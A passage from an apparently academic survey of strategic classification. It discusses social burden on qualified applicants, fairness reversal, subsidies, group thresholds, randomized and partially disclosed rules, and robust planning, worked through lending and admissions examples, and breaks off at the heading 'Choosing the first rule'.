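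This argument is weaker if some people never respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for a single score, no stable threshold exists when any randomly chosen fraction of the population never changes its features and everyone else responds perfectly. If group A includes a few such people and the threshold is 75, everyone else within reach moves to 75, so the only people still presenting scores from 60 to 74 are qualified people who did not respond. The bank could admit them by lowering its threshold to 60, but in the next round everyone else would adjust to 60. A bank that refits its rule to each year's data will swing back and forth between the threshold it would use if nobody gamed the score and a higher one.

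### Why the gap between groups grows

The *social gap* is the social burden of the disadvantaged group minus that of the advantaged group. Milli and colleagues show that raising the threshold widens this gap under two kinds of disadvantage.

A group is *disadvantaged in cost* if every change of features costs its members κ times as much as it costs the other group, with κ greater than 1. Suppose that the qualified members of both groups have the same range of features. The least costly route to acceptance is then the same for both, and the disadvantaged group pays κ times as much for it. This gives:

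social gap = (κ − 1) × the advantaged group's burden

The advantaged group's burden never falls as the threshold rises, so the gap never falls either. In the running example, κ is 2 and the gap equals group A's burden, which is 0.0625 at a threshold of 70 and 0.25 at 80. Milli and colleagues give the example of universities that let new parents of either sex stop the tenure clock for a year. The policy widened the difference between the shares of men and women who got tenure. The suggested reason is that women still did more of the childcare, so the extra year gave men more time for research.

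A group is *disadvantaged in features* if, at every level of likelihood, a larger share of its qualified members than of another group's fall below that level. One cause is a feature that means different things in different groups. Grammatical errors in a job application may be a sign of carelessness, but careful people also make them when writing in a second language. A qualified non-native speaker then looks weaker than an equally qualified native speaker.

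The proof is simplest when each unit of likelihood has a fixed cost, α. Everyone who starts below a given unit of the climb has to pay for that unit. Adding up the units gives a group's burden, where F(l) is the share of its qualified members who start below l:

burden = α × ∫ F(l) dl, from 0 to τ

Subtracting one group's burden from the other's gives:

social gap = α × ∫ [F_dis(l) − F_adv(l)] dl, from 0 to τ

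The difference in brackets is positive at every level because more of the disadvantaged group's qualified members start below that level. The gap is therefore positive, and a higher threshold widens it by adding more positive terms to the sum.

For other cost functions, the saving from starting slightly higher replaces α, and the proof requires that this saving not shrink as the threshold rises. This condition holds if each further step costs at least as much as the one before. It can fail if most of the expense is a single fee, such as the price of a course that brings any student up to standard. The burden is then the fee multiplied by the share of qualified people who fall short, so the gap between the groups' burdens shrinks once the threshold is so high that nearly everyone in both groups falls short.

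The two kinds of disadvantage can produce the same social gap. Suppose a group C has group A's costs, but its qualified members' scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80 instead of between 60 and 100. At a threshold of 80, its burden is 0.50, the same as group B's. The social gap alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a group needs help with its costs or a fairer reading of its records.

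### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated the theorems with 301,536 credit scores of Black and white Americans, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, lenders typically required 58 for a loan at the best rates. The researchers counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months.

Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers across the whole range of scores, as the definition of disadvantage in features requires. The likelihood of repayment also rose steadily with the score, so a threshold on the score can serve as a threshold on the likelihood of repayment.

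The rest of the study relies on assumed costs. Milli and colleagues first assumed that raising a score by one point costs every borrower the same fixed amount, and calculated the social gap at every threshold for several such costs. The gap always widened as the threshold rose, and it widened faster when points cost more. It widened faster still when they assumed that points cost Black borrowers more than white borrowers, which they consider plausible because the wage gap makes it harder for Black borrowers to pay down debts.

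Once the two groups' scores differ in the required way and costs are linear, the theorem guarantees the widening gap that these curves show. The empirical finding is the difference between the groups' scores among people who repaid. The study did not measure what it costs anyone to gain a point, whether that cost differs by race, or whether lenders have raised their thresholds because of gaming. The scores also date from a time when borrowers already knew that lenders used them, so they are not the untouched features that the model starts with. Other researchers have used the same data to study what happens when a lender accepts more of the disadvantaged group.

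### Which costs to count

Social burden includes costs that nobody would pay. A qualified member of group B who starts at 60 would need to spend 2.00 to reach a threshold of 80, but the loan is worth only 1 to her. She would give up, so her loss would be 1 rather than 2.00.

Other researchers measure this burden differently. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, average the costs of people's best responses. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses the share of qualified people who adapt. Milli and colleagues also discuss *social utility*, which measures how well off qualified people are after they respond. The choice of measure matters a great deal, as the qualified members of groups A and B show at a threshold of 80.

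| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Least cost of acceptance (social burden) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cost that people actually pay | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Share of people who adapt | 50% | 25% |
| Cost paid plus the value of loans lost | 0.25 | 0.375 |

A quarter of group B's qualified members have given up and spend nothing. This is the only reason the group appears better off than group A when measured by what people spend or by the share who adapt. Both measures are misleading wherever a rule puts acceptance out of reach for many qualified people.

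The last row, social utility, comes closest to measuring what people lose. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that under this measure, more accuracy still leaves qualified people worse off and the disadvantaged group still does no better than the other. But the gap between the groups need not keep growing. In the running example, the gap is 0.0625 at a threshold of 70 and 0.125 at 80, and it stays at 0.125 up to 100 because a rejected person in either group can lose no more than the loan. Milli and colleagues prefer social burden because it does not depend on assumptions about how people respond. Social burden is best read as the height of the barrier that a rule puts in front of qualified people.

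As the model applies them, these measures all omit the harm that gaming does to honest applicants. At a threshold of 60 the burden is zero, because the model lets the bank lend to everyone who passes. If loans are scarce, unqualified people take some of the qualified applicants' places, so a lower threshold may be worse for qualified people than its measured burden implies.

### When the trade-off disappears

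The trade-off theorem assumes that costs follow qualification, and an example shows what can happen when they do not. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants are qualified. Nine in ten of the qualified applicants have several credit lines and none of the unqualified do, but anyone can open several at a cost of 0.5. All of the qualified applicants and a fifth of the unqualified have a long account history, which nobody else could acquire at a cost of less than 1.

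If nobody responded to the rule, the bank's best choice would be to accept everyone with several credit lines, and it would misjudge only 5% of applicants. Once people respond, everyone who lacks credit lines opens some, so the bank accepts everybody and is wrong half the time. The social burden is 0.05 because one in ten qualified people had to open credit lines. If the bank uses account history instead, its error rate falls to about 10% and the social burden falls to zero. These costs violate the theorem's assumption because the stronger sign of qualification is easier to acquire, which is a common reason to worry about gaming.

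The proof also assumes that effort never makes anyone more qualified. It relies on accuracy falling when the bank accepts people whose initial likelihood of being qualified was below one half. If every point gained reflects a real improvement, the bank already makes no mistakes about group A at a threshold of 60, so a higher threshold would not improve its accuracy. Milli and colleagues accept that some burden on qualified people may be tolerable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve.

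### If people respond imperfectly

The size of the burden also depends on how well the institution expects people to respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all populations in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold falls. They prove that, for a single score and under mild further assumptions, the best threshold for people who respond perfectly is at least as high as the best threshold for any of these populations. An institution that plans for perfect responses therefore imposes at least as much burden as one that plans for any other behaviour in this class.

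Such an institution can also lose accuracy. Suppose that 60% of group A never respond. At a threshold of 80, the bank wrongly rejects those who start between 60 and 79 and never respond, who make up 12% of the group. At a threshold of 60, its only mistakes are accepting those who start between 40 and 59 and do respond, who make up 8%. The lower threshold is better for the bank and reduces the burden from 0.25 to zero.

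Jagadeesan and colleagues model *noisy response*, in which each person aims at a threshold that differs from the real one by a random amount. When cost is proportional to the distance moved, the burden of the best rule is strictly lower than with perfect responses. In simulations with 100,000 people, the best threshold and the burden both fell as responses became noisier. The model also restores stable thresholds in populations where some people never respond. But social burden counts only the least cost of acceptance, so it leaves out the money and effort people waste by aiming too high or too low.

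Some evidence suggests that models of lending should not assume perfect responses. Jagadeesan and colleagues examined the credit data that the burden study had used, where the usual cutoff was 620 on the original scale of 300 to 850. They found neither the spike at the cutoff nor the gap below it that perfect responses would produce, though they note that lenders may use different cutoffs and other information. Restaurant ratings on Yelp, which the site rounds to the nearest half star, show no significant jump at the rounding points either. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted marks while grading, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. If few borrowers move to the cutoff, lenders have less reason to raise it, and qualified people have less reason to accept the burden of a higher one.

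### If applicants move first

In the standard model, the institution announces its rule and applicants respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on who updates faster. If a platform retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages weekly, the platform will adjust to each change long before the next one. The spammers then do best to choose messages by anticipating the platform's reaction, which makes them the leaders. Ride-hailing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the shortage to raise fares, and logging back on.

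Both sides can gain from this reversal. In one of the paper's examples, an institution predicts a numerical outcome with a linear formula, and every applicant can shift their features by up to a distance D to raise their prediction. The further applicants shift, the less weight the institution puts on those features. If the institution leads, applicants take its weights as given and shift by the full D. If applicants lead, they never shift by more than 1, because any further shift would lose them more through reduced weights than it gained.

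When D is 2 and the true weights are scaled to a length of 1, the shift raises applicants' predictions by 0.4 if the institution leads and by 0.5 if the applicants lead. When applicants lead, they also move half as far, and the institution's avoidable prediction loss is 0.25 instead of 0.40. The order makes no difference when D is 1 or less. Zrnic and colleagues similarly prove that both sides do at least as well when applicants lead in logistic regression, a standard method of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome.

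The effect of the reversed order on qualified people is less clear. In the logistic example, only unqualified applicants can change their features, so reversing the order cannot save qualified applicants any effort. The model also assumes that applicants jointly choose one shift in their features, which a platform's drivers might manage but a bank's borrowers probably would not. Zrnic and colleagues did not measure social burden, and they write that the effect of the reversed order on the population is not yet fully understood.

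### Equally accurate rules with different burdens

An institution can also reduce the burden directly when it trains its rule. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss after people respond + λ × total individual burden of the qualified people in the data

Setting λ to zero gives the usual robust rule, and larger values give more weight to the burden. In tests on credit-card default data with simulated responses, a mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Similar penalties raised applicants' average benefit and the chance that a rejected applicant could win acceptance with reasonable effort.

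This result does not contradict the trade-off theorem. Accuracy usually levels off near its peak, so lowering the threshold slightly from τ* reduces accuracy very little, while the burden falls at its normal rate. With several features, an institution can also choose among rules that are about equally accurate but differ in what applicants must do to meet them. Barrainkua and colleagues also report a training method that lowered the burden on every group in real datasets without reducing overall accuracy. Unlike remedies that treat groups differently, the method does not require data on group membership.

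Hikri and Rosenfeld found in 2026 that the most accurate rules can impose comparatively low burdens. In the artificial population where vagueness made a linear rule more accurate, the rule that ignored gaming had a very low burden. The standard robust rule had a very high one because it made mistakes only by rejecting qualified people. Publishing three possible rules gave the highest accuracy and a very low burden again. In a second artificial population, with bell-shaped groups, the burden fell at first as the institution published more possible rules, then rose moderately.

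They also trained many rules to predict employment from Alabama census records, allowing different amounts of vagueness. The burden was highest for moderately accurate rules and consistently lower for the most accurate ones. The least accurate rules formed two clusters, one with a low burden and one with a high burden. Rules with the same accuracy often imposed very different burdens, although the differences were smaller among the most accurate rules.

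These measurements compare many separately trained rules, including some poorly trained ones, whereas the theorem concerns one institution that raises one threshold. The burden in the experiment also depended on how far people moved, regardless of whether the move made them look more employable. The simulated people could change any feature, including their age and citizenship. The results are good evidence that accuracy does not determine burden once a rule uses several features, but they provide little evidence of how large the burden on real applicants would be.

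## The case for correcting unequal costs between groups

A bank that considers the burden on qualified people may choose a lower threshold, but members of group B will still pay twice as much as members of group A for every point they gain. Some researchers therefore argue that remedies should address this difference. Their proposals include paying part of group B's costs, setting a separate threshold for the group, and training the rule to meet a fairness standard. Some of these remedies can leave the disadvantaged group worse off once people respond to them.

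### Why a single threshold favours group A

Suppose the bank sets its threshold at 75. Members of group A can reach it if they start at 55 or above, so the bank lends to those who start between 55 and 59, who will not repay. Members of group B can reach it only if they start at 65 or above, so the bank turns away those who start between 60 and 64, who would have repaid. Every threshold strictly between 70 and 80 produces both mistakes, in different proportions.

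Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the pattern is general. Let τ be the original score at which members of a group become qualified, and let c(x) be the price of a score x for that group. The threshold σ that judges the group perfectly is the highest score that someone who starts at τ would pay to reach:

c(σ) − c(τ) = 1

In the running example, σ is 80 for group A and 70 for group B. If its threshold were below 70, the bank could raise it and avoid bad loans in both groups without turning away anyone qualified. If its threshold were above 80, the bank could lower it and accept more qualified people without making any bad loans. The bank therefore chooses a threshold from 70 to 80, however it weighs bad loans against lost customers. In that range, the only errors it can make are accepting unqualified members of group A and rejecting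 qualified members of group B.

Hu and colleagues extend the result to rules with several features, provided that each unit of change has a fixed cost. They also allow for scores that understate the ability of the disadvantaged group, so that its members are qualified at a lower score. The institution in the model knows both groups' costs exactly, but it still makes mistakes because it has to apply one rule to everybody.

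How costs grow with the score determines which group the institution prefers to make mistakes about. Suppose the groups are the same size, scores are spread evenly, one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, and the institution considers a wrongful refusal as bad as a bad loan. If each further point costs more than the one before, the institution does best with the higher threshold, and all its mistakes are wrongful refusals of disadvantaged applicants. If each further point costs less, it does best with the lower threshold, and all its mistakes are bad loans to the advantaged group. In the running example every point costs the same, so the bank is equally accurate at any threshold from 70 to 80.

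*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* proposes minimising the error rate of whichever group has the higher one, which is one way to break that tie. The bank would then choose 75, where it misjudges 5% of each group. But the result is still unequal, because the bank mistakenly gives loans to members of group A and mistakenly denies them to members of group B.

### How a subsidy can hurt the people who receive it

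If unequal costs cause the mistakes, an obvious remedy is to pay part of group B's costs. Hu and colleagues analyse an institution that chooses both a threshold and a subsidy to minimise a weighted sum of its mistakes and its spending. They prove that the institution's best plan can leave some members of each group worse off and nobody better off.

In the running example, suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 70 and would spend up to twice what a loan is worth to an applicant to avoid one mistake. Its best plan is to pay half of group B's costs and raise the threshold to 80. Members of group B can then add 20 points, just like members of group A, so the bank makes no mistakes. For every 200 applicants, it avoids 10 bad loans and pays subsidies equal to what 10 loans are worth to applicants.

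| Original score (group B) | Threshold of 70, no subsidy | Threshold of 80, bank pays half | Threshold of 70, bank pays half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Rejected | Rejected | Pays 0.75, accepted |
| 60 | Pays 1.00, accepted | Pays 1.00, accepted | Pays 0.50, accepted |
| 65 | Pays 0.50, accepted | Pays 0.75, accepted | Pays 0.25, accepted |
| 75 | Accepted at no cost | Pays 0.25, accepted | Accepted at no cost |

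Under the bank's plan, each point costs a member of group B half as much, but she needs ten more. Someone who starts at 60 pays the same as before, and everyone who starts between 61 and 79 pays more. Group A is also worse off, because its unqualified members no longer get loans and a qualified member who starts at 60 pays 1.00 instead of 0.50. The bank can safely demand a higher score because the subsidy lets qualified members of group B reach it.

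In Hu and colleagues' main example, some members of the subsidised group also lose their loans. On a scale of 0 to 100, members of the advantaged group are qualified at 40 or above, and members of the disadvantaged group at 30 or above. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its threshold at 39.8 and classifies everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly. With a subsidy, it pays 44% of that group's costs, raises the threshold to 54.6, and turns away qualified members who start between 30 and 34.8. A member who starts at 35 still gets in, but the cost she bears herself rises from 0.47 to 0.99.

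They find a similar outcome for an institution that considers wrongful refusals twice as bad as wrongful acceptances, although the effect is tiny. The subsidy covers 0.6% of costs, and the threshold rises from 55 to 55.2. If the institution instead pays each member's costs up to a fixed amount, some people can gain, but the average member of either group can still lose. In some cases, both groups and the institution would have preferred that nobody could change their features.

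The theorem proves only that a subsidy can do harm, and its effect depends heavily on the bank's starting threshold. If the threshold had already been 80, the same subsidy would have helped group B a great deal. Members who start between 60 and 69 could have gotten loans, those who start between 70 and 79 would have paid half as much, and nobody in group A would have lost anything.

Hu and colleagues reply that a conscientious institution can avoid the paradox by leaving its rule unchanged when it introduces a subsidy. The last column of the table shows that this works for group B. However, unqualified members of group B who start between 50 and 59 can now reach 70 as well, so the bank's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and the bank must also pay for the subsidy. A bank that cares only about accuracy would not voluntarily leave its rule unchanged.

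Money may also be the wrong kind of help. Hu and colleagues' subsidy covers only the financial cost of adapting, but they note that adapting also takes time, information and social connections, and that the same expense is a greater burden on someone with less.

### A separate threshold for each group

Without a subsidy, the bank could still accept exactly the 40% of each group who are qualified by setting a threshold of 80 for group A and 70 for group B. The social burden would then be 0.25 for group A and 0.125 for group B, reversing the usual gap.

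The main obstacle to separate thresholds for each group is the law. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) note in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that it is often illegal to use protected categories such as race or sex explicitly in a decision, and Hu and colleagues rule out separate thresholds for the same reason. Applicants may also object, because a member of group A who starts at 75 has to bear a cost of 0.25 to get her loan, while a member of group B with the same score and the same chance of repaying bears none.

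A defender can answer that the two thresholds require equal effort. In either group, the least qualified person the bank wants to accept starts at 60 and must spend 1.00 to get in, on 20 points at 0.05 each in group A or 10 points at 0.10 each in group B. But the effort is equal only if everyone in a group faces the same costs. A wealthy member of group B who can add 20 points would reach 70 from a score of 50, while a poor member of group A who can add only 10 would fail to reach 80 from a score of 65. Group membership predicts a person's costs only roughly, and the fairness of the thresholds depends on how accurate that prediction is.

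### Why equal acceptance rates can leave unequal costs

Many institutions instead train a single rule to satisfy a *fairness constraint*. They use data on group membership during training, but the finished rule does not take it as an input. Demographic parity requires the rule to accept the groups at equal rates. *Equality of opportunity* requires it to accept qualified people at equal rates across groups.

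Institutions usually check these constraints against the features people had before they responded. Groups A and B have the same original scores, so any shared threshold satisfies both constraints under this check. Once people respond, the bank's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for group A than for group B at every threshold from 70 to 80.

Checking the constraint after people respond solves only part of the problem. At a threshold of 70, the bank accepts every qualified person in both groups, which is perfect equality of opportunity, but the burden on group B is 0.125, twice group A's 0.0625. Keswani and Celis prove more generally that a threshold rule that accepts groups at equal rates can still impose higher costs on the disadvantaged group if the groups differ in their features or in the cost of changing them.

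Keswani and Celis propose limiting the difference in costs during training. That difference is hard to control directly because it depends on each group's acceptance rate, how steeply its costs rise, and how far its rejected members are from the threshold. They combine these quantities into an upper bound on the difference and require the rule to keep the bound low, alongside the usual limit on unequal acceptance rates. The method works for a single score, and for linear rules with several features if costs are linear or quadratic. On the FICO credit data and on census income data, adapting cost the minority group less under the resulting rules than under the rules they replaced. Because the constraint applies to the rule itself, the institution cannot cancel the benefit to the group by raising its threshold, as it can with a subsidy.

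Making it easier to adapt also helps unqualified people to game the rule. Keswani and Celis defend their approach by stressing that people often adapt to correct an institution's mistake. Black activists, for example, rewrite harmless posts or replace them with screenshots because moderation software flags words associated with race. They also describe two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus payment. One uses it all to pay down her debt, while the other saves half. The first gets a higher credit score, although the two are about equally likely to repay a loan. If the advantaged group can already make such adjustments, refusing to make them easier for others preserves its advantage.

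Measuring the cost is a more serious difficulty. One measure that Keswani and Celis set out is the average that members of a group actually spend. This makes group B look better off than group A, because fewer members of group B find it worthwhile to respond. A bank that relied on this figure alone would conclude that group A needed the help.

### How a fair rule can become less fair

Fairness constraints can also increase the unfairness they are meant to reduce. Estornell and colleagues compare a rule trained only for accuracy with one trained to balance accuracy against the gap between groups. Neither rule accounts for how people will respond to it. When people do respond, the rule trained to be fair can end up with the larger gap, which the researchers call *fairness reversal*.

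For example, suppose two groups are the same size, with scores spread evenly from 50 to 100 in the advantaged group and from 0 to 100 in the disadvantaged group. People who score at least 60 are qualified, and everybody can add 20 points at the same cost. If nobody adds points, the most accurate threshold is 60. If a regulator then limits the gap in acceptance rates to 30 percentage points, the most accurate threshold that complies is 70.

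| Rule | Acceptance rates before people respond | Gap | Acceptance rates after people respond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, threshold of 60 | 80% and 40% | 40 points | 100% and 60% | 40 points |
| Fair, threshold of 70 | 60% and 30% | 30 points | 100% and 50% | 50 points |

The fair rule narrows the gap by raising the threshold from 60 to 70. This excludes people who score from 60 to 69, twice as many of whom belong to the advantaged group. But these people are close to the threshold and can easily raise their scores enough to pass. Their responses in effect lower the threshold from 60 to 40 under the baseline rule and from 70 to 50 under the fair rule. The gap between the groups is widest at 50, because a threshold there admits the whole advantaged group and as few of the other group as possible. The fair rule therefore ends up with a wider gap than the baseline.

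Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a single score and under mild conditions, the fair rule can become less fair than the baseline if and only if its threshold is higher. This reversal occurs when the distance people can move falls within a certain range. In the example, they must be able to add more than 15 points. The result covers gaps in acceptance rates overall, among qualified people, and among unqualified people. A fair rule tends to have a higher threshold than the baseline when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the baseline threshold.

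The theory is weaker for rules with several features. If the fair rule is stricter, some cost function would reverse its effect, but the costs applicants actually face may differ. Estornell and colleagues therefore also tested two leading methods of fair training on several standard datasets with simulated responses. The effect often reversed, and in most of those cases the fair rule was stricter.

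The reversal in the example happens because the rule was trained as if nobody would respond. It does not require unequal costs, since everybody can add the same 20 points. A bank that expected the extra 20 points could set its threshold at 90, which would have the effect of 70 and produce the intended gap of 30 points. The finding is therefore a strong objection to fairness constraints that ignore people's responses, but a weaker one to constraints that anticipate them. However, a threshold of 90 imposes a much larger burden on qualified people. If the groups also differ in cost, no single adjustment will produce the intended threshold for both.

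### Revealing only part of the fairness constraint

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute reversal to institutions disclosing which constraint they use. If applicants know the constraint, the advantaged group has the means to exploit it. But they also argue that complete secrecy harms qualified people.

Suppose the bank secretly uses thresholds of 80 for group A and 70 for group B, and applicants assume a single threshold of 75. A member of group A who starts at 60 spends 0.75 to reach 75, and the bank still rejects her. A member of group B who starts at 62 gives up because reaching 75 would cost 1.30, although 0.80 would have been enough. Lv and colleagues prove that hiding group-specific thresholds reduces the number of qualified people the institution accepts. They also argue that hiding the thresholds raises costs for both groups, but their proof assumes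 that people who overshoot the real threshold then incur a further cost to come back down to it, which they would have no reason to do.

Their compromise is to publish a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies. The list might contain demographic parity, two other standards, and no constraint at all. An applicant who knows nothing more gives each possibility a probability of 25%. She chooses the change with the best expected return, sees whether the institution accepts her, and adjusts the probabilities. For instance, if she is rejected with an application that would probably have succeeded under demographic parity, she lowers the probability that demographic parity applies, then applies again. The vague rules that Hikri and Rosenfeld studied also involve a published list, but applicants facing those rules respond only if they can be certain of acceptance.

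Lv and colleagues simulated up to 40 rounds of applications using data on credit-card defaults, incomes, diabetes and mobile payments. The gap in acceptance rates was markedly smaller with partial disclosure than with full disclosure. The number of qualified people accepted with partial disclosure was higher than under secrecy, and often at least as high as with full disclosure.

This protection may not last, however. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the real constraint if its decisions differ detectably from those of the alternatives. Applicants who have worked out the constraint can exploit it as if the institution had announced it. The simulations show some movement in that direction. With slow learners, the gap rose from 17.0 percentage points after 5 rounds to 18.8 after 40, and with fast learners it rose from 18.2 to 19.6. The main simulations used even slower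 learners, which prolongs the protection from secrecy.

In the proposal's favour, these increases are small, and over the same rounds the institution accepted more qualified people. Few borrowers would apply to one lender 40 times, so real applicants might learn more slowly than simulated ones. But they can also learn from each other, or from paid advisers who have seen many applications. Group A can probably afford advisers more easily, in which case partial disclosure would add another unequal cost.

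### Drawing the threshold at random

All these remedies compare groups. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, start from a different principle, *individual fairness*, which requires an institution to treat similar people similarly. They express it as a limit on how quickly treatment may change from one person to the next:

difference in expected treatment ≤ M × distance between the two people's features

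"Treatment" can mean either the decision or the cost of responding to the rule, and M is a constant that the institution chooses. With a threshold of 80, a member of group A who starts at 60 incurs a cost of 1.00 and gets a loan, while someone who starts at 59.9 incurs no cost and gets no loan. The differences in decision and cost stay just as large however close to 60 the second person starts, so no value of M is high enough. Zuo and Khalili prove that every fixed threshold fails this way if it accepts some people and rejects others after they respond, and if differences in features always produce differences in the score.

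Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the threshold at random. Suppose the bank draws a threshold uniformly at random between 75 and 85 for each member of group A, who then responds to it. A person who starts at 59 has a 40% chance of getting a loan, one who starts at 60 has a 50% chance, and each further point up to 65 adds another 10 percentage points. An institution can keep the chance of acceptance from changing too quickly with the starting score by limiting the probability it assigns to any small range of thresholds. To find the most accurate lottery within that limit, Zuo and Khalili divide the possible thresholds into narrow bands and use linear programming to choose a probability for each band.

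The lottery makes mistakes that a well-chosen fixed threshold avoids. In the example, the bank would misjudge 2.5% of group A, compared with none at a fixed threshold of 80. Zuo and Khalili measured the loss with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted people who are qualified with the share of qualified people who are accepted. On simulated borrowers based on FICO data, they reduced the steepest change in treatment from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score fell from 0.986 to 0.975. The loss was much larger on records of 18,692 law students, used to predict who would pass the bar exam. There, the steepest change fell from 3.16 to 0.56, and the F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.587.

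An applicant might reasonably object that a lottery treats identical people differently. Two members of group A who both start at 60 have the same chance, but one may draw a threshold of 76 and the other 84. Zuo and Khalili define fairness by expected treatment, which is equal for these two applicants. Whether that is enough depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or what happens to them. In the model, people see their threshold before they respond. If they had to prepare first, some would raise their scores and still fail.

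Randomising does little by itself to correct unequal costs between groups. In the simulated credit data, the gap in acceptance rates between Black and white borrowers was about 36 percentage points with or without the lottery. When Zuo and Khalili gave each group its own lottery, the gap was 5.0 points, compared with 11.5 under fixed group thresholds, but the F1 score fell from 0.857 to 0.756. Separate lotteries also use group membership in the decision, so they face the same legal obstacle as separate thresholds.

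### Reducing the burden on the worst-off group

A gap between groups can also close because the better-off group loses. If the bank keeps group B's threshold at 80 and raises group A's to about 88, both groups have a burden of 0.50, but nobody in group B gains. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a rule by the burden on the worst-off group. Their training method, MISOB (short for "minimax social burden"), is meant for institutions that tell rejected people how to reverse the decision.

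They define a group's burden as the product of two numbers:

burden = average cost of the recommended change for qualified people who are rejected × share of qualified people who are rejected

Barrainkua and colleagues say they adopt the definition of Milli and colleagues, but their formula counts the cost of whatever the institution recommends, whereas Milli and colleagues count the lowest cost at which a person could be accepted. Suppose the bank has a threshold of 80 but advises every rejected applicant to aim for 85. The burden on group A is then 0.25 by the older definition and 0.375 by the newer one. The newer definition includes the extra cost that bad advice imposes on anyone who follows it, but it also means that two institutions with identical rules can have different burdens.

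MISOB first trains an ordinary rule, then works out the recommended change for each qualified person whom the rule rejects. It retrains the rule after giving each person i in the data this weight:

weight of i = 1 + α × N × (burden of i ÷ total burden)

N is the number of people, and α sets how much a person's burden affects their weight. With 100 people and an α of 0.3, someone who bears a tenth of the total burden gets a weight of 4, while someone with no burden gets a weight of 1. Training therefore strongly favors a rule that accepts the first person outright. The process then repeats. Because it never uses group membership, an institution can train the rule once and then check the results for any groups, including combinations such as race and gender.

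Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on census income data, using three existing methods of generating recommendations. They compared it with an uncorrected neural network and a standard correction that enforces equality of opportunity. The table shows the burden on whichever gender had the higher one, averaged over ten runs.

| Source of the recommendations | No correction | Equality of opportunity | MISOB |
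|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 |
| Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method | 1.29 | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| CCHVAE | 6.43 | 12.97 | 4.18 |

MISOB reduced the burden by 35% to 45%, and accuracy stayed at 81% or rose to 82%. The standard correction achieved equality by accepting almost no qualified people of either gender, yet its accuracy was 80%. Burden under the newer definition also depends heavily on the advice. In the first column, it ranges from 1.29 to 6.43, even though the uncorrected rule is the same in all three rows.

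The gap in burden between groups sometimes grew under MISOB. When the researchers compared races using Growing Spheres, it rose from 0.03 to 0.85, but the burden on the worst-off race fell from 4.56 to 3.01. Every race was better off, which supports their argument against judging a rule by the gap alone.

These gains started from a low base, however. The uncorrected rule accepted only 32% of qualified people in the gender it treated worse, and MISOB raised that to 55%. Much of the improvement may come from a more lenient rule. With α above 0.5, accuracy could fall. MISOB also trains the rule on people's original features and does not account for the possibility that unqualified people might follow the same advice. Barrainkua and colleagues suggest modelling recourse as a Stackelberg game in future work.

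The tests also leave out unequal costs. They measure cost as the straight-line distance between the old and new features, so the same change has the same cost for every group. MISOB could use a cost function that assigns group B a higher cost per point, but the institution would then need to know who belongs to group B, or have some other way to estimate each person's cost.

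## The case for robust planning when today's rule changes tomorrow's costs

Thresholds, subsidies and fairness constraints depend on what it costs people to change their features. Most research on them treats that cost as fixed, but a rule can change it. If a university drops an entrance test this year, next year's applicants will face a different market for tutoring and essay coaching. Alhanouti and colleagues argue that an institution should plan for this when choosing a rule. Accepting slightly worse decisions this year may give it better results overall if that makes gaming harder next year.

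### Two years of applicants

In their model, the same university decides in two stages, each with new applicants. In the first stage, the university knows what it costs applicants to change their features and announces a linear rule with weights w. In the second, it learns the new costs and then announces a second rule, w'. When it chooses w, it knows only that the new costs will fall within an uncertainty set, which itself depends on w.

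The worst-case method of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld assumes that the set of possible costs is the same whichever rule the institution picks, and that the institution can never revise its rule. Sommer and colleagues (2025) let a rule change the price of help with applications, but they assume the institution can foresee that price exactly.

Alhanouti and colleagues describe each feature's new cost with a number ω, which is easiest to read as how easy the feature is to change. In their main experiment, an applicant who changes one feature by d units pays:

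cost = 0.5 × √σ × d ÷ ω

Here σ is the feature's entry in the table of first-stage costs, which is 3 for SAT scores, and ω is 1 in the first stage. Since admission is worth 1, an applicant will move her score by at most 2 ÷ √3, or 1.155 standard deviations. Halving ω always halves this distance, so if ω falls to 0.5 in the second stage, she will move her score by at most 0.577 standard deviations.

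The entry for extracurricular activities is 6. Alhanouti and colleagues describe these activities as twice as costly to change, but because of the square root, a unit costs about 1.41 times as much.

The uncertainty set contains every combination of ω values that satisfies a list of linear inequalities:

F × ω ≤ h + G × w

The numbers in h set a baseline, G determines how the weight on each feature moves the limits, and F determines how ease of change in one feature restricts ease of change in another. The first inequality in the admissions experiment is:

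0.9 ω₁ + 0.3 ω₂ ≤ 0.5 + 1.5 w₁ + 0.9 w₂

Feature 1 is the SAT score and feature 2 is extracurricular activities. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, the right-hand side is 1.91, so ω₁ can be as high as 2.12. In the worst case for the university, next year's applicants could move their SAT scores by 2.45 units instead of 1.155.

### Choosing the first rule

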